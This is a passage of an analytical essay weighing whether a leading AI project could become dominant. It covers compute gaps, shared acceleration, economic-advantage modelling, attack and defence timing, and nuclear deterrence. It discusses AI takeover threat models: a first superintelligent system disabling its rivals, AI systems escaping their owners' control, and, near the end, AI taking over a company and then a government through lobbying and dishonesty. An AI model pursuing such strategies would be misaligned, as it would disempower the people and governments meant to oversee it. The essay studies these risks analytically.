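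Four months is a low estimate. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best systems. The index also suggests a longer lag, since OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about eight points on it, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

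The lag may also be longer for abilities that matter in a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

The leading American companies are closer to one another. In the May data, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The interval for OpenAI's model runs from 155.8 to 167.5, so the index can't reliably separate the four companies. In November, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied. But these comparisons cover mostly released models, so a company could have a larger lead internally.

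The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would have been 7% of its current level about 27 months ago.

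Electricity accounts for only part of this gap. The Chinese site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946. The Chinese site therefore has around 30% of the power but 7% of the computing capacity. Its operator, Huawei, is also China's leading designer of AI chips, and Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that its chips will provide roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia's. There is no comparable gap among American companies, as the largest sites by power, which serve Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI, are within about 26% of one another.

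Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, partly because capability spreads. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Parekh (2026) lists three channels: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). In November 2026, Washington and American AI companies moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result.

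These figures support both sides of the argument. A laboratory without the most computing power can follow closely if it can learn from the leader, and Langley's model doesn't allow for such learning. But the leader and its government can interfere with that learning, so the short leads of the past few years could grow longer. Suppose progress became ten times faster and the leader was nine months ahead. If every laboratory sped up on the same day, the leader would stay ahead by nine months of today's progress. If each sped up only on reaching the same level of capability, the lead would grow to 90 months of today's progress.

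### When laboratories accelerate together

The argument for a singleton assumes that one project crosses the acceleration threshold by itself. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can cross it together even if no member could alone. He gives each developer a reproduction number for the gains it makes and uses itself, and a second set of numbers for how much its gains help the others.

Suppose three laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. Each laboratory's total is then 1.1, which is above 1, so a small gain shared by all three grows. If one laboratory stopped exchanging ideas, its total would fall to 0.6 and the others' to 0.85, and gains would fade at all three. A leader that withdrew to protect its lead could therefore end its own acceleration. This applies only if the leader depends on the others. If its internal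 number were 1.2, it could keep its discoveries secret and still accelerate.

Burtsev simulated three arrangements of this kind. AGI and superintelligence are at the same points on his scale as before.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Laboratories that share a lot | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
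| Competing blocs with some leakage between them | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The laboratories that share a lot go from AGI to superintelligence fastest, although they put in the least effort. As in his other simulations, the years are not forecasts. In the closed arrangement, the gaps between laboratories gradually widen as differences in their internal feedback accumulate. The argument for dominance fits that arrangement best, but laboratories that share a lot could have an intelligence explosion without a clear leader.

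### Dominance through wealth

A leader might also dominate by becoming much richer than everyone else. Sytsma (2026) modelled this possibility for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In the model, AI can replace human labour completely.

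A decisive economic advantage exists when feedback between these gaps makes an early lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. For example, wider use of AI produces data that improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. This feedback can make a lead grow even if each gap would shrink on its own. Suppose the gaps in use and quality, measured on a logarithmic scale, would each close at 20% a year without feedback. If one unit of either gap adds 0.9 units a year to the other, two equal gaps grow at 70% a year. If it adds only 0.1 units, they shrink at 10% a year.

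Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 parameter combinations, drawn at random from wide ranges, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years while the gap was still widening. At that gap, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's annual income. The results depend on how long the initial advantage lasts and how quickly investment responds to it.

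| Length of initial advantage | Hundredfold gap, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 44.8% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 45.6% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 58.4% | 62.0% |

A head start that lasts eight times as long raises the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. In this model, the strength of the feedback matters more than the length of the head start.

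According to RAND, the advantage emerges from a whole economy and doesn't require any single technological measure to cross a threshold. The model supports this in principle. In 82 runs, the leader opened a hundredfold gap even though its technological lead did not reinforce itself. In 80 of these, the leader invested its higher income in hardware, which raised its income further.

But in the other 1,942 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, the technological lead did reinforce itself. Sytsma drew the parameter for this effect from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value makes the lead self-reinforcing, so about 62.5% of the runs, or 2,500, assumed such a lead from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The headline range of about 40% to 60% mostly reflects how often the sampling assumed a self-reinforcing lead, so it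 can't be used as the probability that a real leader would become dominant.

The upper end of that range also has a weak basis. Sytsma derived 0.5 from an estimate of how much faster the leader's technology would grow than the follower's. If that difference stayed constant at 0.5 a year, a technological lead of 1.65 to 1 would grow to about 245 to 1 in ten years. But the model applies 0.5 to the logarithm of the lead, so the difference in growth rates widens as the lead grows. With no other feedback, the same initial lead would grow to a 33-digit ratio in ten years. High values therefore produce hundredfold gaps much too easily.

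The most useful results concern the follower's options. Once the leader was five times as rich, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand. A strong response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of cases where it was. Acting earlier worked better. According to Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with a self-reinforcing technological lead and 14.5 years without one.

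Income is not the same as power over rivals, and the model leaves out armies, alliances and the possibility that AI systems escape their owners' control. The United States economy is commonly estimated to be at least several hundred times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons still make attacking it very dangerous.

### Can the leader attack before its rivals can defend?

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligent system or to several. They assume that the first powerful AI system will try to disable every potential rival, and that later systems will prepare to defend themselves. Three lengths of time then determine the outcome:

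- the lag, which is how far the second system is behind the first
- the attack time, which the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack
- the defence time, which the second system needs to protect itself.

The first system can attack after its takeoff plus the attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff and the defence time. If both takeoffs last equally long, they cancel out, and a single system wins whenever

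attack time < lag + defence time.

With a lag of four months and a defence time of 30 days, the attacker has about 150 days. If the lag is 12 days, as in the example where everyone speeds up together, the attacker has 42 days. An attack that needed six months of weapons production would come too late in either case.

The inequality favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up for its lag as well as prepare its defence. If defending takes longer than attacking, one system wins even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively assign a fairly high probability to defending taking longer than attacking, and also to the lag being longer than the attack time. They illustrate the range of outcomes with random values for the lag, attack time and defence time. When the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack about 6 and the defence about 3, one system wins almost every time.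 When the lag averages 15 and the attack about 30, one system wins in about 0.3% of cases.

They base their estimate partly on research on cyberattacks, which finds that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little but may lose it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker is left with about one it can use, on average. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better AI would therefore help attackers at first and could later make some systems secure.

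The assumption that takeoffs are equally long is a weak point in the model, for the same reason that Kokotajlo gave up his original argument. If public research speeds up everyone at once, the second system's takeoff may be shorter than the first's, which would shrink the lag between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any actor without a defence, so they assume that such an attack exists and model only when it would come.

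### Factories, sabotage and nuclear weapons

A leader with a brilliant design for a weapon would still have to build it, test it and teach its forces to use it. AI can speed up design much more than it can speed up building a factory. Burtsev gives a similar example for AI itself. In one scenario, software alone would take 11.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, but superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it takes about 15.6 years to reach what superintelligence needs. Physical limits like these give the follower time, but they don't close the gap with the leader by themselves.

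Rivals could use that time to interfere. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes an argument from *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries would have a strong reason to attack the leading project pre-emptively if they believed a decisive advantage was possible. Data centres are large, hard to hide, and vulnerable to hackers and missiles. The reason to attack grows stronger as a project appears to get closer to the dominance threshold.

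Nuclear deterrence is the most serious obstacle to overpowering a major state. To overcome it, according to the same essay, a leader must defeat at least one of the conditions that deterrence depends on:

1. The victim's leaders must be alive and willing to retaliate.
2. Enough of their weapons must survive the first attack.
3. The retaliation must do damage that the attacker cares about.

Destroying the weapons requires extreme reliability. If a state has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, it has only a 60% chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. A missile defence could reduce the damage, but building one that covers a whole country would take time and be hard to hide.

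An AI system acting for itself might not satisfy the third condition, because it has no population to protect. But it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres, so its rivals could threaten those until it had replacements they couldn't reach.

Deterrence works best between states, which are also the actors that sceptics find easiest to imagine winning. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war "handily", though Christiano doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take over the government through lobbying, activism and some dishonesty, and he usually imagines that AI systems would already have taken over the company. An agent better than any group of humans at persuasion and building coalitions would be well suited to this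 kind of takeover. Nuclear weapons offer no protection against it, because whoever takes control of the state also gets the weapons.
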